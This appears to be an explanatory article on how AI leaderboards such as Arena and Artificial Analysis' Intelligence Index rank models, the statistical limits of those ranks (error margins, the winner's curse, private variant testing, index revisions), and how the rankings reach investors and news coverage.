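# How AI benchmark leaderboards affect investment and public beliefs about AI capability

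## What AI leaderboards are and how they reach investors

An AI leaderboard is a public table that ranks AI models by their scores on tests, called benchmarks, or by how often users prefer their answers. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, so anyone can compare two models by running both through it. Most of the models near the top, known as frontier models, come from a few developers: Anthropic (whose models are called Claude), OpenAI (GPT), Google DeepMind (Gemini) and Meta (Muse). Models from Chinese firms such as Alibaba and Moonshot usually rank some places lower.

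Researchers built the first AI leaderboards to track progress in their own field. Now labs quote their ranks when they launch a model, reporters repeat them, and people with money at stake use them to guess which company is ahead and how fast the technology is improving. Whether those guesses move prices, and whether they should, depends partly on what a rank measures.

### Three kinds of leaderboard

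The simplest kind of leaderboard reports scores on a single exam with fixed answers. One current example is HLE-Diamond, which has 1,000 questions, half on reasoning and half on knowledge. The Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI refined them from an older benchmark called Humanity's Last Exam. Each model gets one attempt at each question, and a language model checks its answer against the official one. When the testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026) ran the exam in October, Claude Opus 5.5 got 68% right and GPT-6 Astra got 64%. Both scored 78% on the reasoning half, so the whole gap came from the knowledge half, where Claude scored 58% and GPT-6 Astra scored 50%. The results are easy to read, but an exam like this can no longer rank the best models once they get almost everything right.

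Arena, which began as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, in 2023, ranks models by blind voting and has no answer key. A user sees two answers side by side without knowing which models wrote them, and votes for the better one. The Next Web's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026) counted more than 10 million such votes by June. Arena turns them into a rating of the type chess players have, known as Elo, in which only the gap between two ratings means anything. If models A and B have ratings R_A and R_B, the share of votes A should win against B is

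1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400)).

A gap of 400 points means the higher-rated model wins about ten times in eleven. The gaps at the top are much smaller. In the last week of November, Gemini 4 Carbon led the text table with 1527 points and Claude Fable 5.2 came eighth with 1502, according to IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly Chinese report on Arena's standings. Those 25 points imply that voters would pick Carbon over Fable about 54 times in 100.

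A composite index averages scores from several benchmarks into one number. Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index combines nine benchmarks in four equally weighted categories: knowledge work, coding, science and general. *Intelligence Benchmarking*, published by the firm, lists weights of between 5% and 15% for individual tests. HLE-Diamond has a weight of 10%, so a model that gained ten points on it and none elsewhere would rise one point on the Index. The firm calls the Index a more useful comparison than any other metric in existence, but acknowledges that the tests are mostly text, in English, and may not suit every use.

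Artificial Analysis changes the tests in its index as they stop separating the top models. In September it dropped a science test that the top models had saturated (Artificial Analysis, 2026), and on 27 October it released a full new version. Scores from different versions are not comparable. GPT-6 Astra scored 61 on 3 September (Artificial Analysis, *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra*, 2026), 53 at the end of that month (Artificial Analysis, *Gemini 4 Argon*, 2026), and 57 in late October. These differences came from changes to the index, but on a chart they would look like the model getting worse and then recovering.

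The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research organisation Epoch AI, is another composite. It combines results from many benchmarks to place every model on one scale of general capability. A method Epoch introduced in November also estimates the probability that one model is more capable than another. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, put this probability at 72% for GPT-6 Astra over Claude Opus 5.5 and 99% for Astra over Claude Fable 5.1. A plain ranking would place Astra above both models without showing that its placement above Opus 5.5 has a 28% chance of being wrong.

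### Who leads

At the end of November 2026, different companies led different leaderboards. Google's models held the top three places in Arena's text table. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, released on 9 November, led Arena's tables for web development and for agents (models that carry out tasks over many steps). It also led the Intelligence Index, where *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed* (O’Shei, 2026) gives its score as 65. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra entered that index in second place a week later. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) places it five points above GPT-6 Astra's 57, at 62.

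| Leaderboard | First | Second | Date (2026) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arena, text | Gemini 4 Carbon, 1527 ±10 | Gemini 4 Argon, 1520 ±5 | 23–29 November | IT之家 |
| Arena, web development | Claude Fable 5.2, 1822 ±15 | Claude Opus 5.5, 1820 ±11 | 23–29 November | IT之家 |
| Arena, agents (net improvement) | Claude Fable 5.2, 27.44% ±3 | Claude Opus 5.5, 19.12% ±2.07 | 23–29 November | IT之家 |
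| Intelligence Index | Claude Fable 5.2, 65 | GPT-6.2 Astra, 62 | 17 November | O’Shei; Artificial Analysis |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | Claude Fable 5.2, 174 | GPT-6 Astra, 169 | 11 November | Bogaart and colleagues |

Only the agent table has a clear winner after accounting for error margins. The top two models in the text table are tied, as are the top two in the web development table. GPT-6.2 Astra has since joined Fable 5.2 at the top of Epoch's index.

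OpenAI ranks first on another benchmark, GDPx, which the research firm SemiAnalysis launched in November with 206 tasks in eleven fields, from chip design to quantitative trading. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first but described it as bad at software engineering. Even within one composite, the new Intelligence Index, six different models each led at least one of the nine tests when it came out in October.

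Leads have also been short. IT之家 reported that Claude Fable 5 was first in Arena's text table at the start of August and still first, by two points, at the start of September. *Gemini 4 系列包揽 Arena 文本榜前三* (杨, 2026), published on the Chinese site DoNews, reports that Claude Opus 5.5 took first place on 27 September with a score of 1509, Gemini 4 Argon passed it four days later with 1525, and Carbon passed Argon at the end of October with 1528. The leading model has therefore changed at least three times since the summer, but only one of those changes moved the lead to a different company.

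The lead on the Intelligence Index changed faster. Opus 5.5 led with 58 on 27 October. The next day, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reported a score of 59 for Carbon, which Google had so far opened only to selected users. By 11 November Fable 5.2 had passed both, so the lead went from Anthropic to Google and back in about two weeks.

### Why outsiders rely on rankings

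Investors use leaderboard rankings as a substitute for information they would rather have but can't easily get, such as which model customers will still be paying for in two years.

Judging a model directly takes work. A few conversations will not reveal the difference between 65 and 61 on the Intelligence Index, and repeating the test is slow and expensive. O'Shei reports that Fable 5.2 took 45 minutes and cost $26.54 per task on average. Epoch AI ran a trial closer to what a buyer wants to know, giving six models real tasks from its own office. Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* found that none of the six, including the two that top Epoch's own index, met the standard Epoch sets for employees. Few investors can run a trial like that, and those who can will not do it for every release.

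The companies' accounts are of limited help to investors judging AI models. OpenAI and Anthropic grew up as private companies, which don't have to publish quarterly results. Google DeepMind and Meta's AI lab are part of large listed companies that earn most of their money from advertising, so the effect of a good or bad model is hard to see in the group's results. Revenue also lags a model's launch, because customers have to try the model, sign contracts and use it for a while, and the company then reports some weeks after the quarter ends. In that time the lead on the Intelligence Index can change more than once. Leaderboard ranks are free to read and often appear on the day a model launches.

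### From a test score to a price

Leaderboard results reach markets in six steps, and the process can stop at any of them. Google's mid-November release of its Gemini 4 Neon model illustrates the early steps.

1. Someone tests the model. Neon scored 61 at its highest effort setting in Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026). The link fails here if the test rewards something customers do not buy, if the lab has tuned the model to the test, or if few people will pay for the setting on test. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58 on the Index at maximum effort and 35 at low effort, for about a tenth of the cost.

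2. The leaderboard publishes a rank. Neon's 61 put it third, one point above Carbon. A rank throws away both the distance between places and the margin of error. On Arena's text table Neon and Meta's Muse Wonder had the same 1512 points, and one took third place and the other fourth.

3. The lab and the press repeat the rank. Constantin (2026), in *‘3x the speed and 60% of the cost’*, reported Neon's third place the day after Artificial Analysis published it, under a headline about speed and cost. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all routinely cite Arena ranks in launch announcements, as The Next Web noted. A lab is free to choose the table that flatters it, and in November each of those three companies could point to a first place somewhere.

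4. Readers revise their capability estimates, meaning their beliefs about what AI can do and how fast it is improving. Only a surprise does this. Third place is bad news about Google to someone who expected first and good news to someone who expected sixth. A reader who had already tried the model, or who never trusted the table, may not budge.

5. Money moves. For this it is not enough to believe that Neon is good. An investor has to believe that it will earn Alphabet, Google's parent company, more than the share price already assumes. If the lab is private there may be no share to buy, and the belief has to find some other outlet: a rival's shares, a chip supplier's, a betting market, the next funding round. Sometimes it finds none.

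6. The labs respond. They can release sooner, cut prices, buy more computing power or aim the next model at the test, and that model then goes back to the first step. Neon was Google's fourth model in seven weeks, and OpenAI priced GPT-6.2 Astra 20% below GPT-6 Astra. But ordinary competition for customers would explain both moves even if no leaderboard existed.

A company's share price may stay flat after its model reaches first place on a leaderboard because investors don't believe the ranking, because they already expected it, or because the company's profits don't depend on it. The price alone is not enough to tell which explanation is right.

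### How researchers measure a reaction

The usual tool is the event study, which compares price moves around a dated event with the moves expected without it. Shares rise and fall with the whole market, so the researcher first uses an earlier, quiet period to estimate how a given share normally follows the market. Suppose it tends to move 1.2% when the market moves 1%. If the market rises 1% on the day of a launch and the share rises 3%, the market accounts for 1.2 points of the rise, and the remaining 1.8 points are the abnormal return.

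One abnormal return proves little, because many shares move by a percent or two on days with no news. Researchers add up the abnormal returns over a window of a few days, average these totals across many events, and test whether the result is larger than normal price fluctuations would produce. The method's weakness is that abnormal returns can also include reactions to other news in the window, such as the company's earnings report or a central bank's change in interest rates. A longer window captures slow reactions but also includes more of this other news.

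Researchers look at bonds to gauge beliefs about the economy as a whole. A bond is a loan that investors can trade, and its yield is the yearly return to someone who buys it at today's price and holds it until the borrower repays. Price and yield move in opposite directions. A bond that pays $100 in a year yields about 4.2% at a price of $96 and about 5.3% at $95. Changes in yield are usually much smaller, so traders count them in basis points, or hundredths of a percentage point. A rise from 4.20% to 4.25% is five basis points.

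The choice of event determines what a study can show, whatever the asset. Most studies in this area use a model's release as the event. A release combines the product, its price, the lab's own claims, users' first reactions and a leaderboard rank. The release effect is the market's response to all of these together. The rank effect is the part of that response that would disappear if the same model came out on the same day but no leaderboard published its rank. For Neon, the launch and the Intelligence Index result came so close together that a study using daily share prices cannot separate their effects.

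Some launches partly separate the effect of a model's rank from the effect of its release. GPT-6 Astra arrived in September with the same Intelligence Index score as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and five points below Claude Fable 5.1, so any jump in prices at its launch would be unlikely to have come from its position on that index. However, Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that the model took first place on Epoch's index, with 166 to Fable 5.1's 164, and a jump could have come from that ranking. Researchers studying rank effects therefore have to specify which leaderboard they mean.

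Revisions of an index offer a cleaner case, because they can change the standings while the models stay the same. Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, trailed the leader by 3 points under the old version of the Intelligence Index and by 12 under the version of 27 October. The 12-point gap counts Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro as the best open-weight model, although Moonshot had not yet released its weights. The revision was enough to quadruple the gap, so any investor reaction to that increase would be a reaction to the leaderboard rather than to a change in the models.

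## How much a top rank says about capability

A ranking can change while the models stay the same if an index is revised, different people vote, or a lab enters twenty versions of a model and publishes only the best. Chance can also change it. First place is still evidence that a model is good, but the strength of that evidence depends on how large these effects are compared with the leads at the top, which are small. Arena is the best leaderboard to examine first because outside researchers have audited it and its staff have responded publicly.

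### From votes to a score

Arena turns its votes into a ranking with the Bradley-Terry model, a 1952 method for estimating skill from paired contests. Arena's formula for the win rate at a lead of d points, 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)), comes from this model.

With a 20-point lead, the leader should win about 53% of the votes, since 1/(1 + 10^(−20/400)) ≈ 0.53. With a 100-point lead, it should win about 64%.

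Chess ratings follow the same curve but change a little after every game. Bradley-Terry instead uses all the votes together to find the scores that make those votes most likely. With only two models, if A wins 529 of 1,000 votes against B, the best-fitting lead is 400 × log10(529/471), or 20 points. With hundreds of models, a computer solves for all the scores at once, which allows comparisons between models that were never paired. If A leads B by 20 points and B leads C by 20, then A leads C by 40 and should win about 56% of the votes between them. Arena shows users some pairs far more often than others, so it reweights the votes to keep the common pairs from counting for more.

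A model's lead is estimated from a sample of votes, so it is partly due to chance. For two closely matched models, the standard error of the lead (the typical size of the chance error) is about 347/√n points after n votes between them. That is about 11 points after 1,000 votes and about 6 points after 3,000. Arena's published policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, sets 1,000 votes as the minimum for listing a model. After 1,000 votes, the 20-point lead in the example is less than two standard errors, and two equally good models would produce a gap at least that large about 7% of the time.

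Confirming a small lead takes many votes. At the start of September, Claude Fable 5 led Arena's text leaderboard by two points. Distinguishing two models that close at the usual 95% confidence level would take about 116,000 head-to-head votes between them.

Arena therefore publishes a rank spread next to each model's place in the table, showing the best and worst places the model could hold given every model's error margin. The best possible place is one plus the number of models whose entire margin lies above this model's margin. The worst is one plus the number of other models whose margin reaches higher than the bottom of this model's. In the last week of November, Gemini 4 Carbon had 1527 ±10 points and Gemini 4 Argon had 1520 ±5. Argon's margin reaches up to 1525 and Carbon's reaches down to 1517, so Carbon could be second and Argon could be first. Arena counts models with overlapping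 spreads as tied, but the table still gives each model its own place, which a lab can cite in a launch post.

### What voters reward

Bradley-Terry puts every model on a single scale, which makes sense if voters broadly agree about what a good answer is. Moondra, Lanka and colleagues (2026), in *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading*, tested that assumption on about 89,000 Arena votes covering 52 models and 116 languages. They fitted one ranking to all the votes, then separate rankings for each language, language family and type of task. In the rankings for single language families, the top five models from the global ranking were, on average, 5 to 14 places away from their global rank. One of the five, xAI's Grok-4, ranked last among people writing in Afro-Asiatic languages, the family that includes Arabic.

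Some of the paper's other evidence is weaker than it sounds. Moondra and colleagues report that at least two-thirds of the decisive votes cancel out, meaning that for each of them another user voted the opposite way on the same two models. Closely matched models would produce this result even if every voter had the same tastes. If one model beats another in 57% of votes, 86% of the votes between them cancel. The language result is stronger evidence. A ranking fitted to a small group of votes will match them closely just because there are few of them, and some of the groups had as few as 50. However, random groups of votes did not spread the models nearly as far apart as languages did. A global first place is based on an average over whoever voted, so it can change when the mix of voters does.

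Voters also like answers that look good. In August 2024 LMSYS (2024), the research group that then ran Arena, introduced a correction called style control. It adds terms to the Bradley-Terry formula for differences in length and in the number of headings, bold phrases and list items. This gives an estimate of how much those features affect votes, and each model's score then reflects how it would do if both answers had the same length and formatting. The correction is probably an improvement, but if an answer is longer because it contains more useful information, it removes some of the credit the answer deserves. It also doesn't adjust for other features that may win votes, such as charm or flattery.

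Arena uses the same technique to correct for biases that arise from how its website works. In March 2026 it began turning a tenth of its ordinary single-model chats into contests between two models. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, users in these contests favoured the answer on the left, and favoured models from the same company as the model that had written the earlier replies. Arena added a term for each bias when it started counting these votes in May.

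A harder problem is that everyday questions may be too easy to show which model is more capable. An Arena page comparing scores with prices lists Claude Fable 5 at 1506 points and $40 per million tokens (a token is a word or part of one). It lists GLM-5.3-flash, an open-weight model from the Chinese firm Z.ai, at 1475 points and $0.21. By the formula, users would prefer the Claude model about 54 times in 100, though it costs 190 times as much. But on the October version of the Intelligence Index, which has much harder tasks, Artificial Analysis gave the related GLM-5.3 a score of 32, against 58 for the leader. Both kinds of model probably answer most everyday questions well, which leaves users to choose between them by taste.

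### Why the top score tends to be too high

Suppose a lab has ten equally good variants of a model, each with a true Arena score of 1500. It tests each on about 1,200 votes, which gives a standard error of 10 points, so chance pushes some scores above 1500 and others below. The highest of ten such scores is on average 1.54 standard errors above the true score, so the lab's top variant will usually score about 1515, even though it is no better than the other nine. In Arena's text table in late November, 15 points separated first place from third.

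If several labs have models of about the same quality, the model with the luckiest draw of questions or voters comes first, and its score overstates its ability. This can happen even if no lab cheats. Statisticians call it the winner's curse, a name that comes from auctions for oil fields, in which the company that most overestimates the oil tends to win the bidding.

In November, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, measured the effect on 14 benchmarks, including tests of programming, customer service and following instructions. Their main example is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software engineering tasks for which they had the results of 173 models. They wanted to know how the table would have looked if its makers had happened to choose other tasks of the same kind. New tasks weren't available, so they reused the old ones:

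1. Draw 268 tasks at random from the 500, allowing repeats, and rank all the models again on those tasks alone.
2. Take the winner of this smaller contest and subtract its score on the full 500 tasks from its score on the draw. The difference is mostly luck.
3. Repeat 5,000 times and average the differences.
4. Multiply by √(268/500), or 0.73, because luck matters less with 500 tasks than with 268.

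The draws are smaller than the original set of 500 tasks because resampling all 500 would treat small accidental gaps between nearly tied models as real, making the estimate of luck wrong.

On SWE-bench Verified, two models shared first place with 79.2%, and the correction took 0.9 points off that score. This was more than 7 of the 13 increases in the benchmark's record during 2025. Each of the two leaders came first in only about 30% of the draws, while the model in third place came first in 26%. Xu and colleagues put 13 models in a top tier whose order the benchmark can't determine.

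Across the 14 benchmarks, the correction for first place ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 percentage points and exceeded one point in 7 of them. In 12 of the 14, the top tier held more than one model. To check the method, the researchers ranked the models on half of each benchmark's tasks and scored them again on the other half. The winner's score on the first half differed from its score on the second by an average of 2.38 points before the correction and 0.73 after.

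The top score on SWE-bench Verified is inflated less than it would be if each model's luck were independent, because models tend to pass and fail the same tasks. An easy set of tasks therefore raises all their scores and does less to separate them. A single score of 79% on 500 tasks has a standard error of about 1.8 points, so with independent luck, the best of 13 equally capable models would on average score 3 points too high. Adding tasks also reduces the inflation, but only in proportion to the square root of their number. Halving it would take about 2,000 tasks instead of 500.

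The correction removes only the luck in the choice of tasks. If a lab has trained its model to do well on a particular benchmark, the model will do well on any random draw of tasks from that benchmark, and the correction will count the whole advantage as real.

### Testing in private

A lab can also use the winner's curse on purpose. *The Leaderboard Illusion*, a 2025 NeurIPS paper, argued that Arena's rules let a few large labs do this by testing unreleased models under code names and publishing only the score they liked.

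The researchers used about 2 million past votes and Arena's public records of 243 models. Neither source listed the private tests, so they wrote a script that opened nearly 5,900 contests on the site between January and March 2025 and asked the anonymous models who had made them. Models sometimes get this wrong, so the researchers treat their counts as approximate. Based on these answers, Meta had 27 unreleased variants on the main leaderboard in the run-up to its Llama 4 launch, and Google had 10. The script found no unreleased variants from universities.

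The researchers then tried private testing themselves, with models from Cohere, a developer that competes on the same leaderboard. They entered the same small model twice under different names. The copies scored 1069 and 1052, with four other models between them. Arena replied that the error margins overlap, so the difference is what chance would produce. That is correct, but a lab that sees both scores can still publish the higher one.

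The sharpest disagreement was over how much a lab could gain by testing several variants. *The Leaderboard Illusion* circulated with two different simulation results, a gain of about 100 points from testing 10 variants and a gain of about 50 from testing 20. They can't both be right, because testing more variants should bring a larger gain. The paper's appendix repeats the 50-point figure, which is roughly what its formula gives if the true quality of a lab's variants has a standard deviation of about 20 points. Arena objected that the researchers had chosen the spread arbitrarily. It put the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and said even this disappears as new votes come in.

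Much of the disagreement comes from counting different things. If the variants are identical, the whole gain from picking the highest scorer is luck. For 50 identical variants with 3,000 votes each, the paper's formula gives a gain of about 18 points, not far from Arena's 11. If the variants differ, the highest scorer is usually one that voters really prefer. For 20 variants with a 20-point spread in quality and 3,000 votes each, the expected gain is about 39 points (the paper's formula is an approximation that tends to overestimate), and luck accounts for fewer than 4 of them.

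Arena sees the rest as a good thing because it thinks a benchmark should help developers find their best model. But an investor wants to know whether a model is better at work that customers will pay for. A lab that chooses among 27 candidates by their Arena scores gets the one that Arena's voters prefer, which may not be the one that is best at that work.

Labs also get data from private tests, because they receive another question from a real user in every contest. *The Leaderboard Illusion* estimates that OpenAI received 20.4% of all Arena data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%. The questions are useful to labs because some recur. Of the prompts users sent in December 2024, 7.3% were repeated word for word in January.

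To test how Arena data affects performance, the researchers trained three copies of a small Cohere model, varying only the share of Arena conversations in the training data. They compared each copy with Meta's Llama-3.1-8B on 500 difficult prompts that Arena had collected from its users. The extra Arena data did not improve scores on MMLU, an academic exam unrelated to Arena.

| Share of Arena data in training | Win rate against Llama-3.1-8B | MMLU score |
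|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

Arena pointed out that another AI model, not human voters, judged the answers in this experiment. The researchers had chosen the test because its rankings correlate 98.6% with Arena's own. But that correlation comes from models in general, and it may not hold for a model trained on Arena data. So the experiment is good evidence that such data helps with Arena-style questions, and weaker evidence about how many human votes a model trained on it would win. The exam scores matter more to an outsider, because they stayed flat even though the copy trained on the most Arena data more than doubled its win rate.

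Arena also rejected the charge of favouritism. It said it had published its policy on testing unreleased models in March 2024 and that any developer could enter as many variants as the system had room for. It said it had helped Cohere test nine models since January 2025, two to three times as many as labs like OpenAI or xAI. According to Arena, large labs submitted more variants because they built more models. Even so, equal access to testing most benefits the labs that can afford to train dozens of variants.

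### Llama 4 Maverick

When Meta launched Llama 4 in April 2025, after the 27 private tests, a version of its Maverick model appeared in second place on Arena. Meta had customised this version, listed as "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental", to appeal to human voters. It was different from the open-weight Maverick, which anyone could download and compare.

Arena responded by publishing more than 2,000 of the contests so that people could judge the answers for themselves (quoted in Willison, 8 April 2025). It also added the downloadable version to the leaderboard as a separate entry. Arena wrote that Meta's reading of the policy "did not match what we expect from model providers" and that Meta should have been clearer that the model was customised. It promised to update its rules.

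Meta's second-place rank belonged to an experimental version of Maverick, not the one it had released. This problem differs from the winner's curse, because voters may well have preferred the experimental version, and ten times as many votes might have confirmed its place. An investor who took the rank as a sign that Meta had caught up was judging the wrong model. A few months later, Meta began spending heavily to rebuild its AI team.

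Under Arena's policy in force in late October 2026, a developer that wants a launch-day score for an unreleased model must confirm in writing that the tested model and the public one are identical. If they differ, Arena removes the model until it can test the public version. The developer must also keep the model available for at least 30 days. As late as April, an earlier version of the policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, let developers choose a system prompt (standing instructions that the model reads before the user's question) for their entry. The October version omits that option.

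Developers may still privately test several variants before a release, with no stated limit beyond the system's capacity. They see the results and can withdraw a variant at any time, and Arena shares the conversations with them to help them improve their models. *The Leaderboard Illusion* had recommended capping the number of variants and permanently publishing every score, but Arena adopted neither recommendation.

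If a model collected its votes before release, Arena labels the score preliminary until enough new votes arrive. New votes gradually reduce the effect of luck. If luck biased a score by 11 points over 3,000 early votes, 2,000 new ones would cut the bias to about 7 points, and further voting would keep shrinking it. New votes don't remove an advantage gained by picking the variant best suited to Arena. The label is also most useful to people who wait for the score to settle, but launch coverage appears while it is still preliminary.

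### A new index, a new gap

Composite indexes avoid some of these problems, since no lab can win one by pleasing voters alone, but their results depend on which tests their makers include. For version 5 of the Intelligence Index, Artificial Analysis added two tests, replaced or revised three, kept four, and dropped three. These changes widened the open-weight gap from 3 points to 12.

The published scores make it possible to see where the 12 points came from. The leader was Claude Opus 5.5 with 58, and the best open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro with 46. Multiplying the difference on each test by the test's weight gives its contribution to the gap:

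| Test | Weight | Claude Opus 5.5 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Contribution to the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench-Science (new) | 15% | 59% | 34% | 3.8 points |
| HLE-Diamond (replacement) | 10% | 68% | 37% | 3.1 points |
| FrontierCode 2.0 (new) | 15% | 46% | 28% at most | 2.7 points or more |
| CritPt v2, hard questions (revised) | 10% | 61% | 45% | 1.6 points |

These four tests account for at least 11 of the 12 points, and all four were new or altered in this version. Kimi ranked first on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests command-line work and stayed in the index.

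The old test was too easy, which explains at least part of the gap better than the suspicion that the firm manufactured it. Once the top models score nearly full marks on a test, weaker models appear to catch up. A harder test reveals differences that already existed, so the old 3-point gap was probably too small.

But harder questions also widen the gap between models, by an amount that depends on which questions the test-maker keeps. CritPt v2 has 70 research-level physics questions. For the index, the firm removed the 30 that seven frontier models had all solved on each of five attempts. Kimi trails Opus by 16 points on the remaining 40. If Kimi can also solve the 30 easy ones, the gap on the full set would be about 9 points. Both figures would be correct, but a reader who saw only the larger one would think the models were further apart.

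The 12-point gap in the new version counts Kimi as an open-weight model, although its weights had not yet been released. Among models that people could already download, Artificial Analysis gave the best a score of 32, which is 26 points behind the leader. An investor could therefore find in one announcement that open-weight models trailed by 3, 12 or 26 points, depending on the version of the index and on whether a promised release counts. Someone deciding whether free models will undercut the companies that sell access would draw quite different conclusions from a 3-point gap and a 26-point gap.

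Arena has also had to rebuild some of its measures. Its agent leaderboard includes a score for how well a model responds to correction. Until the end of September, that score only counted whether the model fixed a mistake after the user pointed it out, so a model had to make mistakes to earn any credit, and making more gave it more chances. Arena changed the definition, and two weeks later it replaced a similar measure of how models recover from failed commands, after which many models changed rank. Both changes look like corrections of real faults, but the earlier ranks had seemed just as precise as the new ones.

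### What private tests fix and what they miss

The most common defence against training for a test is to keep the test secret. A lab can't train on questions it has never seen, so high scores have to come from more general ability. In version 5 of the Intelligence Index, 60% of the score comes from tests whose makers keep the questions or answers private, up from less than half.

Even a hidden test could leak, because testing a commercial model usually requires sending the questions to the developer's own servers, where the developer could in principle keep a copy. Outsiders also can't check a hidden test for mistakes or for questions that favour one company. FrontierCode 2.0, which makes up 15% of the index, is a private benchmark from Cognition, a company that sells AI coding tools. Artificial Analysis partly addresses this problem for its own test of factual knowledge by publishing a sample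 of the questions, chosen so that models score about the same on it as on the hidden set.

A secret test is as prone to luck as a public one because, as Xu and colleagues note, the winner's curse comes from having a limited number of tasks, regardless of who can see them. They propose that every leaderboard publish the corrected scores, the range of places each model might hold, and tiers of models that the test can't separate. Arena already publishes something close to that range in its rank spread.

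Another approach is to replace the human voters with AI. Since July 2026, Arena has offered a service called AutoEvals. According to Arena's *Product Changelog*, it ranks models with reward models, which are AI systems that learn from millions of past votes to predict which answer a person would prefer. This is much faster than waiting for people to vote, but it reproduces the voters' biases, and labs may find it easier to tune a model to a fixed reward model than to a changing group of voters. AutoEvals is therefore better suited to a lab's internal testing than to deciding which model is best.

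All of these remedies make an average score more accurate, but for many buyers the average is the wrong measure. A high average shows what a model can usually do, but it doesn't show how badly the model performs at its worst. A model that solves a task once may fail it on a second attempt, or when someone words the task slightly differently.

Reliability matters a great deal to a business that wants to hand a whole job to an AI agent. An agent that gets each step right 97% of the time, with independent errors, will complete a 20-step job without a mistake only about 54% of the time. Two models with nearly the same benchmark score could differ widely in how often they fail this way, and customers might keep paying for the second-ranked model rather than the first.

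### Arena's customers

Arena's funding is another reason to read its rankings with care. The company incorporated in April 2025 and raised $250 million within months, including $150 million in a January 2026 round. That round valued it at $1.7 billion, according to Sherwood News' *AI leaderboard maker LMArena hits $1.7 billion valuation*. Its backers include the venture capital firms Andreessen Horowitz, Felicis, Kleiner Perkins and Lightspeed.

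The revenue comes from AI Evaluations, a service Arena launched in September 2025 to sell AI labs and other companies detailed reports on how models perform with Arena's users. The Next Web reported that sales were running at $30 million a year by December and $100 million by June. Customers pay for what they use, so the $100 million figure projects recent sales over a full year and could fall if a few large labs cut back.

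Arena ranks companies that pay it. Credit-rating agencies have the same conflict of interest because bond issuers pay for their ratings, an arrangement that drew heavy criticism after the 2008 financial crisis. Arena's position is more awkward in one respect, because its chief executive, Anastasios Angelopoulos, has said it competes "for the same dollar" as the companies that supply human feedback for training models. So a lab can pay Arena to help it learn what users like, and Arena also ranks labs' models by how much users like them.

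In a post introducing its platform, Arena, then called LMArena, said that it treats all models the same and ranks only publicly released ones. It publishes some of the votes and the code that computes the scores, and invites people to check the results. Arena's staff don't cast the votes, so they have less room than a rating agency to skew a result. The company also has a strong interest in staying credible, because a leaderboard that nobody trusted would be worth little to the labs.

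Still, Arena's staff decide how often each model appears, when to retire it, which biases to correct and how much data to release, and small leads can depend on choices like these. The October policy doesn't mention payments or require Arena to disclose which labs are customers. The data behind *The Leaderboard Illusion* ends in April 2025, five months before the paid service began, so it can't show whether paying labs do better. Checking that would take a list of the customers and the full record of votes, including votes on models that labs tested but never released.

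## How rankings become news and what the public believes

Arena publishes an error margin for each score and the range of ranks each model might hold. Labs and news stories usually leave out both when they report that a company has taken the lead in AI.

### From launch post to headline

Google released Gemini 3 on 18 November 2025 and chose which test results to quote. For Deep Think, a mode in which the model reasons longer before answering, Google reported 41.0% on Humanity's Last Exam, 93.8% on the science exam GPQA Diamond, and 45.1% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of unfamiliar puzzles. Gemini 3 also quickly took first place on Arena, which the technology site The Verge reported.

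A week later the news had reached the general business press. Lichtenberg (2025) repeated the Arena rank and Google's exam scores in *Markets wipe $250 billion off Nvidia as they digest Google's revenge*, a Fortune story about a fall in Nvidia's shares. The story leaves out error margins and the second-place model's Arena score, so a reader can't tell whether Google led by a little or a lot. It also leaves out what Deep Think costs to run and how many attempts it had at each question. It does say that the model took Humanity's Last Exam without using tools.

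Lichtenberg also described the score incorrectly, writing that Gemini 3 had topped Arena with a record "comprehension and context score". An Arena score measures only which answers users prefer, but a reader would reasonably have taken the rank for an exam result.

Some reporters keep more of the detail. When Gemini 4 Neon and Claude Fable 5.2 came out in November 2026, coverage of both put speed or cost in the headline. Error margins seem harder to fit into a story, and they matter most when the lead is small. In the last week of that month, the scores on Arena's text table implied that voters would split almost evenly between Google's model and Anthropic's. A reporter could still have written accurately that Google was first and Anthropic was eighth, which suggests a much larger gap.

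Lichtenberg's story also gave readers reasons besides the rank to think well of Gemini 3. Marc Benioff, the head of the software company Salesforce, had tried the model and said he was "not going back" to ChatGPT. The investment firm D.A. Davidson called it the "current state of the art". Readers who came away believing that Google had caught up could have got the idea from Benioff, the analysts, the exam scores or Arena. A reaction to launch coverage is therefore no better evidence of a rank effect than a reaction to the launch itself.

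### Why a place on a list can matter

To isolate the effect of a rank, researchers need cases where a list presents two nearly equal things very differently. Economists have found such cases among mutual funds and universities.

Since 1994 the Wall Street Journal has published a quarterly list of the ten mutual funds with the best returns in each investment category. Kaniel and Parham (2017), in *WSJ Category Kings*, compared funds ranked tenth with funds ranked eleventh, which just missed the list. According to Reuter (2014), in *Discussion of “WSJ Category Kings”*, which examined an early version of the paper, the data covered 52 quarters from 2000 to 2012. Luck largely decides which of these funds make the list. A fund that begins the last day of the ranking period in tenth place has more than a 25% chance of finishing the day lower. The two groups should therefore be much alike except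 for the publicity.

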